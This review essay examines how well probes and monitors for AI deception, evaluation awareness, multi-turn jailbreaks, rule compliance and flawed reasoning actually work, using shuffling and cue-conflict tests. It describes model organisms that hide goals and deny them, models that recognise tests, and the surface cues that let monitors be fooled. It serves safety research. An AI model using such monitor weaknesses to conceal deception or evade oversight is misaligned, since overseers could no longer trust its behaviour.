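*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that instruction-pair probes do capture intent. To train one, a researcher tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then adds the same unfinished statement, such as "The blue whale is the…". The probe learns to tell from the activations on those words which instruction the model received. Leaving out the statement's last five tokens keeps the probe from using whether the finished statement is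 true.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layer and tokens used. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. The researchers reason that a different instruction changes the kind of deception the model intends, whereas different facts change only the content.

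That conclusion doesn't follow from the percentages. The design rules out shortcuts based on the response's wording, which is the same in both classes. But the instructions are worded differently, and the activations on the response can carry traces of that wording. A probe that detected only whether the word "deceptive" had appeared earlier would also depend heavily on the choice of instruction and hardly at all on the choice of facts. The percentages also depend on how much the researchers varied each factor, and there is no common scale for comparing a change of instruction with a change of facts.

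A second experiment gives better evidence. For each of 16 types of deception, the researchers prompted the model to deceive or not, using different wording from the training instructions. The probe trained for that type ranked among the top three in 8 of the 16 cases, where chance would give about three. So the probes had learned more than the exact words of their instructions. However, the deceptive examples came from a model that had been told to deceive.

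Lies told without an instruction to deceive can be much harder to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 for lie detectors on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Most of the lies in the test came from models instructed to deceive. The detectors flagged only 9% and 2%, respectively, of the lies told without that instruction. The paper does not treat this as strong evidence that the detectors are broken, because the lies they missed were subtle. In one case, the deceptive answer disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful one.

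### Lying or disobeying

In tests by Natarajan and colleagues, the original instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on one set of lies, so it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, a prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation. The model truthfully answered a question about known software problems, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may score truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

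von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this kind of confusion directly. They had models play characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians, and compared the characters' false answers with truthful answers from the ordinary assistant. At first, each answer followed its own prompt, so a probe could get the label from the prompt alone. When the researchers put both answers after the same character prompt, the AUROC of the instruction-pair probe on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The role-play probe fell less, from 0.941 to 0.819.

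They also asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On a set of such questions, the instruction-pair probe's AUROC was 0.170 and the role-play probe's was 0.393. Nearly all the other published probes in the study also scored far below 0.5. The probes evidently treated disobedience as a sign of lying, which fits the Boeing example.

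Changing the training data helped a lot. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so that telling the truth meant disobeying. It scored 0.976 with the shared character prompt and a perfect 1 on the bracket test. The perfect score is unsurprising because they designed the training data to break the link between truthfulness and obedience, but the character result is more impressive. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, one older probe scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar checks, but only 0.171 with the shared character prompt.

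The two sets of stress tests also define lying differently. Von Klinski and colleagues count a character's false claim as a lie if the ordinary assistant knows better, because the user is misinformed in the same way whether or not the assistant is playing a character. By that definition, the instruction-pair probe failed almost completely, flagging 4% of the peasant's statements. Gupta and colleagues count the same result as a success. A developer has to choose a definition before interpreting the error rates.

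### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the question of intent. Their target is "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that the model believes are false. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, most of which end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Whether the reply is a lie depends on the earlier answer:

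| Reply to the follow-up | Earlier answer was honest | Earlier answer was deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | honest | **lie** |
| "No" | **lie** | honest |

If the four combinations are equally common, neither part alone predicts the label, as in the fire-alarm example. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages. Where models had written their own lies, the researchers added text from other sources so that a probe couldn't rely on who had written the text.

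They then tested the probes on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. Each had a hidden goal, such as inventing citations on AI-safety questions, and denied it when asked. In one comparison, two models denied the same goal, but only one had it. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning so that the text no longer showed which denials were lies. A probe still separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and at its usual threshold it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest ones.

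This controls for wording much more strictly than an instruction pair does, because only the models differ. But the lying model was also the one trained on the goal, so the probe might be detecting familiarity with the topic instead of lying.

A further experiment makes that less likely. The researchers trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but to behave normally with free users. The model denied having this goal to both groups. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users, although the model had been trained on the topic in both cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense doesn't "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. If so, the probe was correct not to flag those denials, but an auditor who tested only the free version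 would have missed the goal.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight model organisms, but 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the others. Its median was 0.908, about the same as the 0.913 for a simple baseline that involved asking the model whether it had lied and using its probabilities of admitting or denying it. The researchers kept only lies that were recognisable from the model's written reasoning, which may have removed harder cases.

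These results show that a probe can use information beyond the wording of an answer, but they don't directly address the stress tests, because the main tests cover lies, sabotage and hidden goals, not sarcasm or rehearsed lines. A probe that detects statements the speaker knows are false might still flag an actor's line.

High scores on ordinary transcripts are weaker evidence about a model's beliefs. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied a probe to that model's activations. The probe detected falsified reports with an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 56.8% of them at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. It had no access to Gemini's activations, so it must have relied on information GLM extracted from the transcripts.

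### Benchmark format and real tests

Evaluation-awareness probes can also respond to format, because developers often train them on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, and benchmark questions have a distinctive layout, such as four lettered options. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the effect of format from that of being a test by presenting both tests and real requests in benchmark and casual formats.

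The real requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and a language model rewrote some of them as benchmark questions. Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark, as casual tests. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual requests of matching length, and the paired probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as a test, based on activations from Llama 3.1 8B.

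| Probe | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, casual format | Real requests, casual format | Real requests, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications matched the format almost perfectly. Formal language did not have the same effect. When the real requests were rewritten in an academic tone but without the benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

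Devbunova concludes that paired training recovered the real difference between testing and use. This conclusion is less certain because each kind of prompt came from its own source. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue contains no obvious sign of a test, so a probe that classified all of these lines correctly may have learned to recognise MuTual. The lines were also shorter than the other prompts. The paired probe classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench as real use, although both are safety benchmarks, so it had apparently not learned a general concept of a test.

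*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompts to test whether models themselves could identify tests when asked. The best open model had an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC fell from 0.644 on ordinary transcripts to 0.491 on these prompts, because it also relied on format. The MuTual lines may partly explain the poor performance, since they give a model little to recognise.

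### Predicting when a model notices

Matching the training prompts more closely doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair had the same style, length and topic, and differed only in whether their wording suggested a test or real use. This removes layout as a cue, but the probe could still learn to detect words such as "benchmark".

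To find out whether a probe detects when a model recognises a test, a researcher needs to know when the model did so, and the source of a prompt doesn't show that. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it thought it was being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then checked whether ten probes, built without knowledge of the sign, could predict when it would appear.

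The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets. The four probes built from contrasting prompts much like the 16 pairs had medians of 0.45 to 0.56. One of these reached 0.931 on the reasoning benchmark BBH. But the BBH prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

The model's own recognition of tests also seemed to depend heavily on format. It added the sign to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but to only 5.0% on HarmBench. Format could be part of how a model recognises a test, so a probe that responds to format isn't always making a mistake. But the researchers calculated AUROC separately for each dataset, where the format varies less, so a probe's ability to distinguish benchmarks from chats did little to raise its AUROC.

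The sign responded to more than format. When the system prompt stated that the model was under evaluation, the rate on HarmBench rose to 94.3%. When it stated the opposite, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tested. However, this model was specially trained, and other models may recognise tests in other ways.

### From format to context as models grow

Larger models may rely less on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to say whether a text came from a test or real use and explain why. Another language model sorted the explanations into categories. In the table, "Format" covers both layout and artificial-looking details, such as a city called "Exampleville".

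| Model | Parameters | Format | Reasoning about the purpose | Recognising a known benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 96.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.8 billion | 90.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 94.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 69.5% | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 66.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 14 billion | 60.0% | 19.5% | 17.5% |

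The trend is clear, but the shift to context is smaller than the title suggests. Singh and Chaudhary group the last two columns as deeper forms of recognition, but remembering a benchmark is arguably another shortcut, since it would fail on a new test. Reasoning about the purpose of the text accounts for at most a fifth of the explanations, and format still accounts for most of them in every model.

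The researchers acknowledge that the models' explanations may also not match how the models reached their answers. A separate analysis estimated how much each token contributed to the verdict. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in Phi-3 Mini and 45% in Phi-3 Medium, so the larger model relied less on a few tokens.

In another experiment, a language model rewrote test prompts to look like real requests. This changed 59.5% of Phi-3 Mini's verdicts and 48.0% of the larger Phi-3 Medium's. In the Gemma models, the share did not fall consistently with size. It was 46.5% for the smallest model, 56.0% for the middle one and 40.5% for the largest.

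A model's size may affect which cues it uses more than how well it identifies tests. Nayan and colleagues found that AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters, while training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17. Their largest models had about 32 billion parameters, so neither study shows which cues the much larger commercial models use. A probe trained on benchmark questions and chat messages can still learn to rely on format even if the model it monitors no longer does.

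## What happens when turns, steps or rules are shuffled instead of words?

Most of the tests so far altered a single prompt or answer, but some harm depends on more than one message. A user might ask a chatbot which cleaning products are unsafe to store together, then what gas they give off, then how much of each would fill a room. An AI agent that deletes a database before backing it up, rather than after, leaves no copy. Keeping a customer's data for 400 days may be legal under one rule and illegal under another. Researchers can test a safety classifier on such cases by shuffling whole turns of a conversation, steps of a task, or the rules that go with each case.

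Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* that attackers can spread their intent over a conversation, escalating gradually so that no single turn looks bad enough to block. But a detector doesn't necessarily need the order of the turns to catch them. The question about filling a room is dangerous wherever it comes in the conversation. A detector might do well just by finding the worst question, even though escalation helps the attacker get an answer.

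### Shuffling the turns of a conversation

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, built a detector that is meant to raise the alarm before a model gives in to a gradual attack. At each turn it does the following:

1. It takes the activations from one layer of the language model, Qwen2.5-7B, after the model has processed the whole conversation up to that point.
2. It reduces them to 69 numbers, which serve as a summary of how risky the conversation looks.
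3. A small network, the transition model, uses the earlier summaries and the user's messages to predict the next summary.
4. Another small network turns the summary into a risk score, and the detector adds this to a running total. It raises the alarm if the total gets too high, or if the total is borderline and simulated continuations of the conversation look dangerous.

The researchers tested how well three designs for the transition model distinguished attacks from harmless conversations, both with the turns in order and with them shuffled.

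| Design | AUROC, turns in order | AUROC, turns shuffled | Above-chance performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.908 | 0.633 | 33% |
| GRU, a recurrent network | 0.856 | 0.608 | 30% |
| MLP, which treats each turn separately | 0.517 | 0.410 | none |

The transformer was 0.408 above chance on intact conversations and 0.133 above it on shuffled ones, so it kept 0.133/0.408, or about a third.

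This is good evidence that the detector is sensitive to the order of turns, but it doesn't show that unordered turns contain little information. Yan and colleagues also ran five guard models on each turn separately and scored each conversation by its worst turn, so shuffling whole turns can't change the score. The guards still reached AUROCs of 0.650 to 0.818 on the same benchmark, so the best of them had 78% of the transformer's above-chance performance without using order. The comparison somewhat favours the guards, which could use the model's harmful reply, while the new detector is supposed to act before it.

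### What the harmless conversations had in common

A detector could also score well by learning which topics attackers often choose. To prevent this, Yan and colleagues took the topic of each attack from its first turn and had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the same topic with about the same number of turns. Three safety classifiers then checked every turn, and GPT-4o rewrote any conversation that one of them flagged.

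Even then, the two kinds of conversation differ in more than how they develop, although the researchers argue otherwise. The attacks contain harmful requests and the harmless conversations don't, and shuffling doesn't remove that difference. The conversations also come from different sources, since a separate system of several AI agents produced the attacks, so writing style may reveal some of the attacks. *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (Debsarkar and Nahata, 2026) found that word counts alone outranked most monitors on a benchmark of backdoored code, partly because people had written the honest programs and language models the backdoored ones. Either difference could account for some of the third that survived.

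### Why did the MLP change?

Shuffling the turns lowered the MLP's AUROC from 0.517 to 0.410, even though the MLP is supposed to treat each turn independently and so shouldn't be affected by their order. This may be because each turn's summary comes from activations that depend on the whole conversation so far. If the researchers shuffled the turns before the language model processed them, the summaries would have changed too.

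If they shuffled the summaries afterwards, the running total could be responsible. The detector updates it like this:

total = max(0, previous total + risk − usual risk)

Suppose the risk in four successive turns differs from the usual level by −1, −1, 2 and 2. A running total that cannot fall below zero goes 0, 0, 2, 4. If the order is changed to 2, −1, 2, −1, the total goes 2, 1, 3, 2. With the alarm threshold at 4, only the first order raises the alarm, although each turn has the same score in both.

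An AUROC of 0.410 is also below chance, which a loss of information alone can't explain. Shuffling apparently changed the two kinds of conversation differently, which could also have affected the transformer's AUROC of 0.633.

Yan and colleagues take the MLP's near-chance result on intact conversations as proof that features of single turns aren't enough, but their other results don't fit that conclusion well. When they removed the transition model, which by their account reduces the system to single-turn classification, the system still caught 83.0% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 9.8%.

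### Training on shuffled sequences

Part of the transformer's drop may come from unfamiliar input, but Yan and colleagues report no test of a version trained on shuffled conversations.

Hu and colleagues come closer to testing whether the order of turns matters. In their own detector, they replaced the part that relates turns to each other with a simple average, and detection got significantly worse. The loss may have little to do with order, because an average also gives every turn the same weight, which dilutes one alarming turn among many dull ones.

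*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) separates these effects on a different task, finding the false parts of a model's answer. A simple classifier that judged each token by itself had an AUROC of 0.730, and a more flexible one reached 0.765. A recurrent network trained and tested on shuffled tokens reached 0.791 because it could combine evidence from the whole answer. The same network reached 0.840 with the tokens in order. Order therefore accounted for 4.9 of the 11 points, or 44%, between the simplest model and the best one. Comparing only those two models would have attributed all 11 points to order.

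### A much smaller effect

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, found that another defence hardly relied on the order of turns. It combines a risk score for the current turn, an analysis of the conversation's history, and a check on whether the model's last reply might help an attacker. The researchers shuffled the history before the analysis and changed nothing else. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama 3 8B.

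Ma and colleagues read this as confirmation that the analysis uses the order of turns. But the increase is about one extra success per 200 attacks, and the unshuffled system's results also varied. Across three experiments with the same attack and the same collection of requests, its attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 0.7% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.0% on Llama.

The test was also unlikely to show an effect of order, because it used an attack called Tempest, which two simpler defences mostly stopped by judging each turn separately. Against another attack, X-Teaming, those defences let through between 17.5% and 86.2% of attempts. In one X-Teaming experiment, removing the history analysis raised the attack's success rate from 1.6% to 26.1%, so the history helped. Shuffling the history in that experiment would have shown whether its order helped too.

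The researchers also report that more than 70% of X-Teaming attacks got past the first turn before the system refused, and they conclude that a defence has to combine evidence across turns. But a filter that checked each turn separately would show the same pattern if the second message were more alarming than the first.

### Shuffling steps can change what the monitor gets to see

Nobody seems to have published a shuffling test of a safety monitor that watches an agent's actions. The closest example is *TRACTA*, a benchmark of 200 simulated military and civil crises, each with 96 events such as cyberattacks and supply delays. It isn't about AI safety, but it shows how a shuffling test can go wrong.

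Romei de Socio, Pozzato and Merlo (2026), in *TRACTA*, trained recurrent networks on three tasks. In two of them, the network receives a window of eight time steps and either detects a dangerous pattern or predicts one. In the third, it classifies the whole crisis. The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

| Task | What they shuffled | Macro-F1, in order | Macro-F1, shuffled |
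|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a pattern | The eight steps within each window | 0.686 | 0.675 |
| Classify the whole crisis | All 96 steps | 0.787 | 0.731 |
| Detect a pattern | All 96 steps, before cutting out the windows | 0.785 | 0.542 |

The last row is weaker evidence that order matters than it looks. When all 96 steps are shuffled first, a window keeps on average fewer than one of its eight original steps (8 × 8/96 = 0.67). The others come from elsewhere in the crisis, including after the window. Romei de Socio and colleagues therefore warn that this version changes content as well as order, and they call it a corruption test. Shuffling within the window, which changes only the order, lowered the score by about one point, although on a different task.

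The same mistake would be easy to make with a monitor that checks an agent's last few actions, because shuffling the whole log would change which actions it checks. Conversation detectors that give early warnings have this problem too, because they evaluate the conversation so far. If the last turn of an attack moves to the front, the detector receives the worst message first.

### Removing the rule

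Companies also use classifiers to check whether a case breaks a written rule. Suppose a rule requires a firm to delete personal data within 90 days, and the firm kept it for 400. A classifier that flags the case may have compared the two numbers, or it may have flagged the case because it sounds like a privacy scandal. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* by changing the rule but not the case. They call a classifier's failure to respond to the change "rule blindness".

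Their main data came from OmniCompliance, a collection of cases in 20 areas such as data protection, health privacy and the policies of online platforms. Each case stated its outcome, for example a fine of 725,000 euros, so the researchers deleted that part. To shuffle the data, they gave each case the rule from another case in the same area, leaving the words of the rule in order. For each version of the data, they trained a new probe on the last token's activation in Llama 3.2 1B, much like the harm probes that compare a prompt with the average harmful and harmless prompt.

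| What the classifier received | AUROC, probe | AUROC, TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| The case and the right rule | 0.952 | 0.896 |
| The case without a rule | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| The case and a shuffled rule | 0.955 | – |
| The case and a rule from another area | 0.955 | – |
| The rule without the case | 0.563 | 0.588 |

The rule made no difference to the probe, and TF-IDF did better without it. Four larger models gave nearly the same result.

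Sadhu and colleagues retrained the probe each time, so their table shows that a probe doesn't need the rule to do well on this data, not that the probe doesn't use the rule, as they conclude. The rule isn't needed because the cases themselves reveal the answer. A direction in the activations that separates positive film reviews from negative ones had an average AUROC of 0.914 on the same cases, presumably because people describe violations in negative terms. The compliance probe clearly beat the best of such simple baselines in 11 of the 20 areas, one short of the target the researchers had set in advance.

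The probe responded strongly to what came last in the text. Its AUROC fell to 0.668 when the rule came after the case instead of before it. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence at the end made the probe miss 72.4% of the violations it had caught, while a similar sentence at the beginning had almost no effect. The added ending made TF-IDF miss only 3.4% of the violations it had caught.

### Benchmarks that don't test the rule

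Sadhu and colleagues then estimated the lexical floor, the best score a word-counting classifier can reach, for seven public compliance benchmarks. They judged that four can't show whether a classifier applies a rule: OmniCompliance (0.896), DynaBench (0.982), AIReg-Bench (0.957) and SafePyramid (above 0.90). Experts had labelled the cases in AIReg-Bench, but the style of the documents still made the label predictable. CompliBench was borderline at 0.879. Only FlexBench (0.802) and IFEval (0.574) passed.

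The paper's own details on SafePyramid contradict its description of all four failures as benchmarks that a classifier can solve without the rule. The rule alone was enough to predict most SafePyramid labels, while the conversation alone did no better than chance, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The benchmark still can't show whether a classifier combines the two, but a classifier that ignored the rule would fail on it.

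The word-counting classifier scored 0.982 on DynaBench when trained on other items from the test set, but did little better than chance when trained on the benchmark's separate training set. A guard model that had never trained on the test items would therefore probably not have learned the same shortcut.

### A guard that cites the rule but doesn't apply it

Some guard models, such as Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, sort text by a fixed list of harms and can't respond to a rule because they aren't given one. Sadhu and colleagues accept that this is a limit on the models' intended use. It would be unfair to count it as a failure of understanding, but a company that used either model to enforce its own rules would still have a problem.

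Latent Policy Guard (LPG), a 4-billion-parameter model, is supposed to apply a list of rules it receives as input. The researchers gave it 200 violations, each with the rule it broke and four irrelevant rules. LPG flagged 182 of them. The researchers then changed the list and counted how many of those 182 verdicts switched to safe.

| Change to the list of rules | Verdicts that switched to safe | Should they switch? |
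|---|---|---|
| Removed the broken rule | 44.5% | yes |
| Replaced it with a rule that allows the same case | 7.1% | yes |
| Added more irrelevant rules | 2.7% | no |

LPG cited the correct position of the relevant rule 91% to 95% of the time, even when the researchers reordered the list. But when they replaced the violated rule with one that permitted the case, LPG changed only about 13 of its 182 verdicts.

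Deleting the broken rule changed 81 of LPG's verdicts, so the summary's claim that deletion leaves accuracy unchanged for every guard tested is too strong. The changes suggest that LPG flags a case that sounds bad if there is a rule on the same subject, without working out what the rule permits. This explains only some of its verdicts, since LPG still flagged more than half of the cases when no relevant rule was left.

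On DynaBench, LPG did much better without any rules (an AUROC of 0.913) than with the right rules (0.681) or the wrong ones (0.687). LPG can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, and the rules took up space it needed for the conversation. Deleting them therefore also let it process more of the conversation, much as shuffling a whole log changes which actions a monitor receives.

### Crossing rules with cases

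Sadhu and colleagues built 200 groups of four items with a crossed design to test whether classifiers can combine a rule with a case at all. In one group, a bank may run simplified checks on dormant accounts below a certain balance, and both accounts hold $2,500.

| | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of $1,000 for retail, $5,000 for institutional | **violation** | allowed |
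| Limit of $5,000 for retail, $1,000 for institutional | allowed | **violation** |

As in the fire-alarm example, neither the rule nor the case predicts the label by itself, and adding separate scores for the two can't predict it either. The two rules contain the same words in a different order, so this also tests word order, as the two prompts about bleach do.

Someone who guessed would get all four items in a group right 6.25% of the time.

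| Classifier | AUROC | Groups with all four right |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.500 | 0% |
| Original probe, three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe retrained on these items | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, no rule | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| LPG, given the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answering at once | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

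This is stronger evidence of rule blindness than the deletions, because here the rule is necessary and the original probe and LPG still did little or no better than chance. However, the items test only the narrow skill of identifying the type of account, finding its limit and comparing two numbers. A guard that fails at this might still respond to a rule that banned or allowed something outright. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

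Llama 3.1 8B did far better when it could write out its reasoning before giving a verdict than when it answered at once. It had the same rule and case both times, so the difference didn't come from missing information. Writing probably helped because the model could work through the account type, the limit and the comparison one at a time. Sadhu and colleagues tested this on only 40 of the 200 groups with one prompt, and they didn't give the other classifiers as much computation. They conclude only that the test is solvable, and leave open whether step-by-step reasoning is necessary.

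### When the monitor checks the answer instead of the reasoning

Other monitors judge another model's reasoning. A model that cheats or sabotages its work may still produce an acceptable result, so these monitors are useful only if they can find a flaw in the steps when the conclusion looks fine.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested this with ordinary mistakes in physics. They collected 237 numbered solutions to hard problems, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error. Eight language models, used as monitors, then looked for the first error.

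Giving the monitors the correct answer raised their balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%. Nearly all the improvement in finding errors came from the solutions with wrong answers, where they caught 29.9 percentage points more. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a flawed argument, they caught 8.3 points fewer, though with so few cases the true change could be zero. A rule that ignored the reasoning and flagged every wrong answer would have caught none of those 24, but its balanced accuracy would have been 88.8%, higher than the average monitor's.

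The researchers then set up a cue conflict. They kept each solution the same and changed only the reference answer they gave seven of the monitors as correct.

- **A wrong solution with a matching reference.** The reference repeated the solution's own wrong answer. Monitors flagged these solutions 65.9 points less often than with the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than with no reference at all.
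- **A sound solution with a conflicting reference.** The reference was a wrong answer from another model. Monitors flagged these solutions 58.0 points more often. In 82.9% of the new flags, they blamed a step in the middle of the argument, although the argument was sound.

All seven monitors moved in the same direction both times. Some had evidently been able to find the errors, since in 177 cases a monitor had picked out exactly the right step without a reference answer. The same monitor then passed the solution in 2 of those cases when given the true answer and in 98 when given the matching false answer.

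Yeadon and colleagues note that trusting the reference can be rational, because a solution that matches a reliable reference is more likely to be right. But a good score is then weak evidence that the monitor can check an argument, so they recommend also testing monitors without the answer. The researchers also found that 16 of the 99 benchmark questions they examined closely had reference answers that were wrong or made no physical sense.

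The study is less informative about sabotage, because nobody had tried to hide the errors, and the error undermined the main argument in only two of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers. But the monitors that were best at finding errors without a reference were no less vulnerable to a false one. Of the solutions with wrong answers, Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% with no reference and 19.2% with a matching false reference. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% and 26.8%, respectively.

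## Does less reliance on surface cues make a monitor more robust?

Shuffling tests and related controlled tests measure what a classifier relies on, but someone who runs a monitor mainly wants to know how often it will be wrong on inputs that differ from the benchmark. Relying on a surface cue causes errors only on inputs that contain the cue without harm, or harm without the cue, so its effect depends on when and how often such inputs occur. The common argument that relying on surface cues makes a classifier fragile, and that relying on them less would make it more robust, is plausible but leaves out this condition.

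### How a cue leads to errors

A filter that flags every prompt containing an alarming word might have a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-negative rate of 5% on a benchmark, because 2% of the harmless prompts contain such a word and 5% of the harmful ones don't. If a pest-control company installed the same filter, and 30% of its customers' questions mentioned killing or poison, the false-positive rate would rise to 30%. If people worded half of their harmful requests mildly, the same filter's false-negative rate would rise to 50%.

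Ordinary users cause false alarms by accident, because their work or hobbies share some vocabulary with harmful requests. A sample of last month's traffic is therefore a fair guide to next month's false alarms. Misses are harder to predict from past attacks, because someone may word a request to evade the filter and reword it after a refusal. Making the filter rely somewhat less on a cue may not help much against such a person if the cue can still change a verdict. Benchmarks often leave out attackers who adapt. *PIDS-Bench*, for example, uses a fixed collection of attacks and gives the attacker no feedback from the detector.

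Sensitivity to word order is a poor measure of robustness. A filter that stops employees from sending out customers' card numbers would correctly give the same verdict on a shuffled message, because nobody can leak a number without including it. By contrast, Li and colleagues found the StruQ version of Llama 3 refusing harmless exam questions that came second in a prompt. That model fails because it is sensitive to order. Insensitivity to order is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for fragility.

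Li and colleagues also give a formal account of shortcut learning, in which training favours a surface feature that carries much more information about the label than the writer's intent does. Taken literally, this can't happen if the labels are correct, because intent then determines the label and no feature can be more informative. More likely, training favours a cue that is nearly as informative as intent and easier to learn, like position in the example with stars and moons. If so, removing one cue may just lead the classifier to learn the next easiest one.

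### Shape and robustness in image networks

Some older studies of image networks tested the link between cues and robustness. In one, *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) tested whether adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. In adversarial training, a program slightly alters each training picture in whatever way most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the altered picture. To disrupt shape, they cut each test picture into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled the squares. In a separate test, they pushed the pixel values to their extremes, which removes much of the texture but keeps outlines. The last two columns of the table cover only pictures that the network classified correctly when intact.

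| Training | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, under attack | Accuracy kept, shuffled | Accuracy kept, texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3% | 0% | 51.5% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary, deliberately underfitted | 69.0% | 0% | 33.4% | 23.1% |
| Mild adversarial | 79.1% | 1.7% | 35.0% | 34.8% |
| Strong adversarial | 66.4% | 31.2% | 20.1% | 51.9% |

The network that best resisted attack was hurt most by shuffling and least by the loss of texture, which suggests that it used shape. But part of the shuffling result may be because weaker networks do badly on shuffled pictures, since the underfitted network also did much worse on them without becoming any harder to attack. The texture result is better evidence, because underfitting hardly affected it.

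Mild adversarial training moved the network about halfway towards the strongly trained one on both tests of shape, but it hardly helped against attack. A network can evidently rely considerably more on shape without becoming much more robust to a strong attack. However, the attack was eight times as strong as the one used in this network's training, so the network may resist weaker attacks.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, tested whether relying on shape makes networks more robust. Geirhos and colleagues had found that networks trained on repainted pictures coped better with noise and blur, and credited this to shape bias. But repainting also makes the training pictures more varied, so Mummadi and colleagues increased shape bias in other ways, such as training on outlines traced from photographs.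 They tested each network on 100 cue-conflict images and on photographs with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and frost. All the networks were about 87% accurate on undamaged photographs.

| Training pictures | Named the shape | Named the texture | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
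| Outlines | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted outlines | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Repainted outlines blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

A network can become much more sensitive to layout without becoming more robust. Training on outlines more than tripled networks' shape bias and made them more sensitive to patch shuffling, but it slightly lowered their accuracy on damaged photographs. In a related comparison, a network trained on outlines kept 34% of its accuracy when images were divided into a 4 × 4 grid and the squares were shuffled, while one trained on photographs kept 67%.

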